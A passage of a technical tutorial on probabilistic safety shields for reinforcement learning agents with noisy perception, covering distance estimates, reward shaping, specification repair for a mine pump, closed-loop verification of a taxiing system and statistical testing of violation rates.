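D(x, a) ← D(x, a) + α · [1 + min_b D(x′, b) − D(x, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, and b ranges over the allowed actions in x′. If x′ is the goal, zero replaces the minimum. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses the equivalent reward of −1 per step, so the value of a state is the negative of the expected number of steps to the goal. The method also sorts distances into bins, with a separate bin for goals that are very far away or unreachable, so that their estimates don't grow forever.

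The input x can be a belief, a sensor reading or a camera image, so this method does not need labels for the safety rule. It still needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal, and a shield that works without those labels.

*Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) takes another approach and trains a network to predict the time between two states in recorded runs. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines this distance as an average over runs that visited both states, which excludes runs in which the agent never arrived. If a robot reaches the goal in 2 steps on 86.5% of journeys and gets stuck on the rest, its learned distance is 2.

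These averages also cannot be safely added together. Suppose the door to a shortcut is open 1% of the time. When it is open, the robot gets through in one step and reaches the goal in one more. Otherwise it takes a detour of ten steps. The learned distance is 1 from the start to the far side of the door and 1 from there to the goal, but the average from start to goal is 9.92. A planner that adds the two parts would estimate 2 steps, as if the door were always open. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) identifies this problem with earlier distances in environments with random outcomes, and proposes a distance that never exceeds the sum of the distances through an intermediate state.

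### Why a discounted value is not a distance

Many agents earn a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. It is tempting to convert their learned values into distances. If arrival on step n is certain, the value is γ^(n−1), so

n = 1 + ln V / ln γ.

The formula works only when arrival is certain. At γ = 0.95, certain arrival on step 14 has a value of 0.95¹³ = 0.513. A 51% chance of arriving on the next step, with no chance of arriving later, has a value of 0.51. The formula gives about 14 steps in both cases, although the second agent will fail to reach the goal almost half the time.

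A planner can distinguish these cases by storing two estimates, the probability of reaching the goal and the expected number of steps when the agent reaches it. One agent would then have estimates of 100% and 14 steps, and the other would have 51% and 1 step.

### Reading again or moving on

With noisy labels, the number of steps also depends on how much evidence the robot needs before it moves. At the junction, the short route takes 2 steps and the safe route takes 6. With λ = 2%, the robot may follow a single reading, which gives the average of 2.54 steps calculated earlier.

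With λ = 1%, one "clear" reading is not enough, because it leaves a 1.16% chance of a spill. Suppose the robot can stop for one step to take a second picture, and that errors in the two pictures are independent. Two "clear" readings lower the risk to 0.12%, and the shield allows the short route. After an alarm on either reading, the robot takes the safe route. This gives three outcomes:

| Readings | Probability | Steps |
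|---|---|---|
| alarm | 13.5% | 6 |
| "clear", then "clear" | 81.3% | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| "clear", then alarm | 5.2% | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The expected distance is 3.61 steps, compared with 6 for a robot that always takes the safe route. The robot enters a spill on 0.1% of journeys, down from 1% at λ = 2%. The stricter threshold adds 1.07 steps per journey, or about 119 steps for each spill avoided.

A third or fourth picture adds little. If a "clear" reading is followed by an alarm, it is worth taking more pictures, because two more "clear" readings would bring the risk below 1%. The best plan with unlimited pictures has an expected distance of 3.55 steps. If the first reading is an alarm, the robot should take the safe route at once, because further pictures would raise the expected remaining distance to 6.53 steps.

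The number of steps a picture uses up matters more. If the robot takes at most two pictures, the second is worthwhile as long as it uses up less than about 3.8 steps. Driving to another viewpoint might use up more than that.

All of this holds only if the errors in the two pictures are independent. If the second picture always gives the same reading as the first, the robot needs only 3.41 steps, which makes the plan look even better. But the robot then drives into a spill on 1% of journeys, the same rate as after a single reading.

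### Planning around stuck states

Suppose the safe route is closed. With λ = 2% and a single reading, the shield blocks the robot after every alarm. The robot is then blocked for good with probability 13.5%, so its expected distance is infinite, however quickly it arrives on the other journeys. Taking more pictures can resolve false alarms, which make up 4.5 of these 13.5 percentage points, but real spills would still block the robot on about 9% of journeys.

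A planner has to consider this before the robot enters the corridor. Suppose there is another corridor that always leads to the goal in 6 steps. The measures of distance give different advice:

| Measure | Junction without a safe route | Other corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 2 | 6 | junction |
| Expected steps, successful runs only | 2 | 6 | junction |
| Discounted cost of 1 per step (γ = 0.95) | 4.39 | 5.30 | junction |
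| Expected steps, all runs | infinite | 6 | other corridor |
| Probability of arrival | 86.5% | 100% | other corridor |

Discounting hides the problem because it limits the penalty for being stuck forever to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 steps. An agent that follows fewest-step potentials also gets extra rewards for approaching the junction.

If every route carries some chance of getting stuck, the expected number of steps is infinite for all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them. One solution is to maximise the probability of arrival first and use the number of steps only to break ties, but this can make the robot take a very long detour to avoid a tiny risk. The other is to count each stuck run as a fixed number of steps. The robot then chooses the junction if that number is below about 32.

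The figure should reflect what happens to a stuck robot in practice. If an operator clears the way after 30 steps on average, the expected distance through the junction becomes

0.865 × 2 + 0.135 × (30 + 2) = 6.05 steps,

about the same as the other corridor. This figure matters a great deal in systems that get stuck often, such as the taxiing robot.

### The growing number of beliefs

The junction is easy to plan for because the belief depends only on how many alarms and "clear" readings the robot has received. In general, every combination of action and reading can lead to a different belief. The taxiing task has three actions and 16 readings, which give 48 combinations per step and about 255 million sequences over five steps. A rule with memory adds more possible states, because the belief must also cover the monitor. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve all such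 planning problems exactly.

A common shortcut calculates the distance from each state as if the labels were perfect, then averages these distances over the belief:

D(b) = Σₛ b(s) · D(s).

At the junction, D is 6 steps with a spill and 2 without one. After one "clear" reading, the average is 2.05 steps. With λ = 1%, the true distance is 3.24 steps if the robot may take one more picture and 6 if it may not. The average is too low because it ignores any later uncertainty about the state, as the averaged risk did in the narrow hall.

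This also makes one more picture look too valuable. After a first alarm, the average is 4.67 steps, so taking another picture seems to lead to the goal in 5.67 steps. That is less than the 6 steps of the safe route, so a planner that relies on the average would stop for the picture, even though the true figure, calculated above, is 6.53 steps.

The alternative is to learn the distance with the belief, or a summary of the history, as the input. Each step counts as 1, so the distance then includes the time spent taking pictures. But the distance jumps at the risk threshold λ. With λ = 1%, a robot with a 0.99% risk can take the short route and needs 2 steps, while one with a 1.01% risk needs another picture and about 3.2 steps. Neural networks tend to smooth out such jumps, so their estimates are least reliable close to the threshold. The shield should always use the risk itself, never the learned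 distance, to decide what to allow.

### Whether shaping still preserves the best policy

An inaccurate distance can ruin a plan, but it does much less harm in a shaping reward. Let Φ_t be the potential at step t. Over a run of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ · (γ · Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t) = γᴺ · Φ_N − Φ₀,

because each potential that the agent gains at one step is subtracted at the next. Φ₀ is the same for every policy. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the conditions of the original proof, which covers problems that never end and problems with an absorbing final state.

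The potential does not have to be correct for this, and it can be a function of the belief. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of how to find the source of a smell, notes that such a potential leaves the optimal policy of a POMDP unchanged. Parać and colleagues use this idea in Prob-IRM, where the potential of a belief is the average of the potentials of the automaton's states, weighted by the probability of each state.

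At the gate, the car starts with a 10% chance that the gate is open and a potential of 0.1c. A false "open" reading raises the potential to 0.845c, and a "shut" reading lowers it back to 0.1c. Without discounting, the car gains 0.745c and then loses the same amount. If the designer instead gave a bonus for every "open" reading, nothing would cancel it, and the car would keep collecting bonuses for standing still while the switch flickered.

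The result can fail in three ways. First, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the best policy can change if the potential is not zero when a run ends. Suppose a run at the gate ends after one action. Waiting earns 0.5, while pushing opens the gate but earns nothing. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the push gets a shaping reward of 0.95 and looks better than waiting. Setting the final potential to zero removes this reward. The procedure listed for Planning for Potential does not do this, so an implementation should add it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits earlier work with extending the theory to episodes that end after a fixed number of steps.

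Errors also fail to cancel if the program reads the same state twice and calculates a different potential Φ each time, because it adds the first value and subtracts the second. The program should therefore store each potential and reuse it at the next step. Planning for Potential does this by carrying the product state forward. If the agent learns its distances during training, the program also has to recalculate the shaping rewards of old experiences before learning from them again.

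The third problem is an error in the original reward. Shaping preserves the policy that is best for the reward the agent actually receives, so if a faulty labeller decides when to give that reward, shaping preserves the wrong policy.

### False goal readings

Suppose the robot's detector reports "goal" in 1% of readings taken away from the goal. On the six-step safe route, the robot takes five readings before it arrives, so it stops early on 4.9% of journeys. These early stops are hard to notice from the average journey length, which falls only from 6 to 5.85 steps.

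Learning makes the problem worse, because the agent learns to do whatever ends a run soonest. If the detector mistakes a poster one step from the start for the goal in half of all readings, a robot standing next to the poster will get a "goal" reading after 2 steps on average. With a penalty of 1 per step, the robot learns to stand by the poster instead of taking the safe route. The learned distance correctly predicts the number of steps until a "goal" reading, but it is unrelated to the distance to the real goal.

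Failing to recognise the goal usually does less harm. If the detector recognises the goal 90% of the time and the robot can wait there, the robot loses only 0.11 steps on average. But if the detector keeps repeating the same error, the robot never finishes.

Designers should therefore use a more reliable signal, such as an electrical contact at a docking station, to end training runs and give the final reward. The noisy label can still be used in the potential, where its errors cancel. Parac and colleagues make the same division in Prob-IRM. If the robot has no such signal in operation, it can require several "goal" readings before it stops, but this will help little at the poster if the detector repeats its mistake.

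### Repairing rules that prevent progress

If the fewest-step distance from the initial state is infinite, the rules leave no route to the goal, and the agent cannot reach it even with perfect labels and good luck. A finite distance does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal, because the model may allow a gate to stay closed however often the car pushes the button. Guaranteeing progress then requires an explicit assumption that repeated pushing will eventually open the gate.

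In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write down such assumptions and change them when they prove false. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a part of linear temporal logic. Its specifications have the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system provides these guarantees". The guarantees can include liveness, meaning that something good happens again and again.

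One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump has to run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no valid action. The system then repairs itself in four steps:

1. A checker compares the labels at each step with the assumptions, and pauses the agent if one of them fails.
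2. The logic-based learning program ILASP weakens the assumptions until they agree with the recorded events.
3. A second program, Spectra, checks whether a controller can still provide all the guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, Spectra produces a behaviour of the environment that no controller can handle. ILASP uses it to weaken the guarantees, and Spectra builds a shield for the result.

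For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. The researchers also added the goal of eventually clearing high water whenever it occurs. This is possible only if methane does not stay forever, so they had to assume that there will always be another two-step period without it.

They prove that a repaired specification agrees with the recorded events and that some controller can satisfy it. The resulting shield keeps the goal reachable but does not make the agent pursue it, so an agent could postpone clearing the water indefinitely. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a shield that does make already trained policies progress toward the goal, provided that the possible transitions are known.

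In tests, the agents first trained while the original assumption held, then faced high water and methane together. The table shows the results for the mine after this change. A run succeeded if it satisfied the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
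| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

In *Seaquest*, the researchers made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. Some divers were then too deep to reach safely, so the repair dropped the requirement to reach those depths and kept the rule about oxygen. After the change, the adaptive shield had a 100% success rate, while a shield built from the original rules had a 0% success rate. The average reward fell from 225 in training to 59, compared with 20 and 22 for two methods that learn to limit violations without a shield.

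Georgescu and colleagues assume that the labelling function is correct. If it is faulty, the checker cannot distinguish a wrong assumption from a wrong label. Suppose the methane sensor gives a false alarm in 0.1% of readings, independently. Over 100 steps with high water, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and one is enough to trigger a repair. The system then weakens the pumping rule even though there was never any methane, and the procedure has no step that restores the original rule.

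A sensor stuck on "methane" is more dangerous because, under the repaired rule, the pump stays off and the mine floods. The checker never raises an alarm, because no finite record can disprove the assumption that a period without methane will come eventually. A designer can replace this assumption with a time limit, such as "within 100 steps", which the checker can test. Before the system weakens a rule that protects people, it should also confirm the violation with a different kind of sensor or ask an operator.

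## Testing the finished shield

To find how often the complete system will break its rule, engineers have to test the labeller, shield, agent and environment together, first in a model where they can compute the rate exactly and then in simulation. They can't infer that rate from measured error rates alone, because many wrong readings don't change what the agent does, while others occur when the action matters.

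### A model of the whole loop

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They replaced the camera and its neural network with a table of probabilities from a confusion matrix, which left a model small enough for PRISM. The same approach works for a shield:

1. Make each model state a pair of the true state and the labeller's report. If the rule has a memory, add two copies of the monitor. One reads the true labels and detects violations, and the other reads the reported labels, as the shield does.
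2. Divide each row of the confusion matrix by its total to get the probability of each report in that true state.
3. After each action, choose the next true state according to the environment model, then the report according to the matching row.
4. Allow only the actions that the shield allows for that report.
5. Compute the probabilities of a violation, of getting stuck and of finishing without either.

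Suppose a car drives at the shut gate as soon as the shield permits it. If the model included only the shield's copy of the monitor and left out the second, the calculated chance of a violation within ten readings would be zero, instead of the 18% calculated earlier.

With λ = 2%, the junction has four pairs:

| True state | Report | Probability | Allowed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| spill | alarm | 9% | safe |
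| spill | "clear" | 1% | safe, short |
| no spill | alarm | 4.5% | safe |
| no spill | "clear" | 85.5% | safe, short |

A robot that takes the short route whenever it is allowed to commits a violation in 1% of runs. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. If the safe route is closed, then under the same model 1% of runs involve a violation, 13.5% get stuck and 85.5% finish safely.

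In the taxiing model, the loop turns particular errors into failures. The network recognised 95.7% of headings to the left but only 51.6% of headings to the right. It mistook right for left in 10.7% of cases, but never mistook left for right in 2,101 images. When it mistakes right for left, the aircraft usually turns further right, which counts as a failure in the model.

Finding zero errors in 2,101 images is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.18%, but Păsăreanu and colleagues left out transitions that never occurred in their data when they computed confidence intervals for the whole system. The interval calculation did not get beyond four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps with single estimates. At the junction, using the upper end of the interval for the miss rate (17.6%) raises the estimated risk to 1.76% per run and 16% over ten runs.

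### The worst, a random and the safest policy

A shield usually leaves the agent some choice, so the probability of a violation depends on the agent's policy. Scarbro and colleagues computed their results for three policies. The worst-case policy picks whichever allowed action does the most harm, the random policy picks among the allowed actions with equal probability, and the safest policy picks the action whose highest risk over all states in the prediction set is lowest. At the junction with λ = 2%, they give these results:

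| Policy | Violations per run | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst allowed (short route after every "clear") | 1% | 2.54 |
| Random | 0.5% | 4.27 |
| Safest | 0% | 6 |

The worst-case figure is an upper limit for every agent that uses the shield, including one that is still learning or is retrained later. The model checker finds a separate worst policy for each outcome, so the highest probability of a violation, the highest probability of getting stuck and the lowest probability of finishing need not add up to 100%. It also lets the policy depend on the true state, which a real agent cannot observe, so the limit is valid but may be higher than any real agent could reach.

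The random policy approximates early training, before the agent has learned any preferences. If even the safest policy fails too often, a more careful agent is unlikely to help much, and the designer has to improve the labeller, the threshold or the equipment.

Engineers can also put the trained policy into the model if it acts only on the current report. A shield that tracks a belief, or an agent that remembers past readings, usually makes the model too large, so engineers must test these systems by simulation. The agent in Scarbro and Mangal's experiments, for example, used its last ten readings and actions.

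### When readings share their errors

A closed-loop model normally draws each report independently, given the true state. For the junction with λ = 1% and two pictures, this gives the 0.1% risk calculated earlier. The model gives the same figure even if the second picture always repeats the first one's error and the true risk is 1%. Over ten runs, it then predicts a 1% chance of a violation, while the true chance is 9.6%.

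The taxiing study similarly assumes that one rejected image does not make the next rejection more likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong, after which the system takes another picture. The check rejected 17.9% of images, and among the rest the network mistook right for left in 4.8% of cases instead of 10.7%. The system gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of ten, the modelled chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step. A wet lens could cause ten rejections in a row far more often.

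The remedy is to add the shared cause to the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate perception model for each environment condition. Suppose that 20% of journeys have glare, and that the classifier misses 42% of spills in glare and 2% otherwise. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing the same spill twice is

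0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 3.6%,

so the robot enters a spill on 0.36% of runs instead of 0.1%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent once the lighting is known, which the engineers can check by photographing test spills twice in each condition.

### Checking the model at a new site

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use Clopper–Pearson intervals for error rates in the closed-loop model and compute the worst result those intervals permit. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. If that probability is 90%, the safety result applies in the new environment with 90% confidence.

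The calculation starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, then updates with the new counts. For the junction, the old interval for the miss rate is 4.9% to 17.6%. If the classifier misses 5 of 50 spills at the new site, the probability that its new miss rate lies in this interval is 87%. If it misses 12, the probability falls to 10%. If it misses none, the probability is only 8%, because the new rate is probably below the interval. A low probability therefore shows that the new site is different, but it may be safer.

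Peper and colleagues recommend using the median over all states as the single figure for the whole system, since states with little data would otherwise dominate. In their tests, the median reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones. For a shield, however, it can hide the most important problem, because hazardous states may be far fewer than half of the total. The minimum is the cautious choice, and the engineers should collect enough images of each hazard to make it usable.

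### Simulation against independent ground truth

In simulation, the test program must count violations using a source that the labeller cannot influence. At the junction, the classifier's own reports would show no violations. The simulator's internal state is the obvious source. On a physical robot, the source can be a moisture sensor or a person reviewing video.

The choice of test images can change the result considerably. Scarbro and Mangal gave their interval shield the error rates of a network trained on simulated camera images instead of those of the real taxiing vision system. With the same dynamics, controller and threshold, failures rose from 25.5% to 32% of runs, and stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 46%.

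In the tests with especially harmful error rates, a search program chose the rates, which stayed fixed throughout each run. The search scored most candidate sets of rates on only five runs each, so a set that causes failures in 25% of runs had a 24% chance of causing none. Where possible, the search looked for rates that harmed the interval shield, and the tests reused those rates for the other shields. In *Obstacle*, the single-belief shield failed in 12% of runs with the rates the search chose and 16% with rates drawn at random from the intervals. The difference may be due to chance, but the search clearly did not find that shield's worst case.

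### What 300 runs without a violation show

If the true risk per run is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. Zero violations in 300 runs therefore give a one-sided 95% upper limit on p of about 1%, and in general the limit after n runs without a violation is about 3/n. For the same 300 runs, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval used earlier has an upper limit of 1.2%. After one violation in 300 runs, the one-sided limit rises to about 1.6%.

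A clean test is weak evidence of a much lower risk. A shield with a true risk of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. The engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the risk the model predicts for the junction with two pictures.

Testers need fewer runs if they place a spill in every one. If 300 such runs produce no violation, the robot enters at most about 1% of spills. Since spills occur on 10% of journeys, the risk per journey is at most about 0.1%. This estimate depends on the 10% figure and on how closely the simulated spills resemble real ones.

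The limit also assumes that the engineers fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose they respond to each violation by adjusting the shield and starting another batch of 300 runs, but the adjustments have no effect and the risk stays at 1% per run. In five batches, they would have a 22% chance of getting at least one without a violation. They should report all batches, or use a fresh set of runs for the final test.

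A run without a violation is also weak evidence of safety if it got stuck. Scarbro and Mangal give an upper limit of 2% for the failure rate of the sampled-belief shield in *Refuel*, but all 200 runs got stuck, so this figure is not evidence about runs that reach the end.

### Comparisons and warning signs

A violation rate is easier to interpret next to the results of other systems in the same situations. At the junction, with an agent that takes the short route whenever it may, the comparison looks like this:

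| System | Violations per run | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 2 |
| Shield that trusts each reading | 1% | 2.54 |
| Shield with two pictures, independent errors | 0.1% | 3.61 |
| Shield with two pictures, repeated errors | 1% | 3.41 |
| Shield with perfect labels | 0% | 2.4 |

The unshielded agent's violation rate shows how dangerous the tests are. If that rate is low, a good result for the shield means little. The shield that treats each reading as correct shows whether handling uncertainty is worth the extra work. If the shield with two pictures has the same violation rate as this one, the second picture probably repeats the errors of the first, and the robot is losing 0.87 steps per run without getting any safer. If the shield with perfect labels also has too many violations, the fault is in the environment model, the rule or the threshold.

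Once the robot is in operation, true labels are scarce, but four figures are cheap to log:

- **Blocking rate.** This is the share of the agent's choices that the shield blocks or replaces. A sudden fall can mean fewer hazards or more missed ones.
- **Stuck rate.** A rise suggests that readings have become less informative or that the robot is visiting new places.
- **Average size of the prediction sets.** Larger sets mean that the classifier is less certain. Small sets can still be wrong.
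- **Frequency of each label.** At the junction, the classifier should raise an alarm on about 135 of 1,000 journeys. If it begins to miss half of all spills, this falls to about 95, well outside the usual variation of about 20 either way. In 100 journeys the difference would be too small to notice.

Two changes can also cancel out in these figures. If spills become twice as common while the classifier begins to miss half of them, it raises an alarm on 14% of journeys, almost the same as before, but the violation rate rises from 1% to 10%. Someone therefore still has to check a sample of readings against the truth from time to time.

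### Tools for running the tests

Until recently, researchers who wanted to use a probabilistic shield had to write much of the connecting software themselves. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) introduced tempestpy, a Python library based on their shield-building program Tempest. The library works with Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning agents and simulated environments.

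The user supplies a model in PRISM's language, a safety property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps" and a risk threshold. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training, and then either gives the agent a list of allowed actions or replaces unsafe ones. The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model.

To save users from building models themselves, Pranger and Könighofer also released MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving characters. The software writes each world's PRISM model automatically, so the model matches the simulation and needs no translation function. It treats any other characters as opponents who act as harmfully as possible.

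In one test, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping north or south. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low and led to high rewards early in training, while the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava even after it had learned the task. In the other test, a shield with a threshold of zero kept the agent away from a patrolling opponent that the unshielded agent never learned to avoid.

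Neither test included wrong labels. The library assumes that the translation function always returns the correct state, but a tester can insert errors in that function at the rates given in a confusion matrix. The simulator still counts violations from the true state. Because the model matches the simulation exactly, any increase in violations must come from the inserted errors. The tester should also try errors that persist for several steps, since independent errors are the easier case.

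When no action meets the threshold, tempestpy allows the least risky ones. The chosen action's risk can then exceed the threshold by any amount, and the earlier bound for whole runs no longer applies. Because the agent never gets stuck, these cases are easy to miss, so the log should record how often they occur.

Outside these grid worlds, users still have to write the model and make sure it matches reality. The library also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to support a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, and PettingZoo, a collection of environments with several agents.
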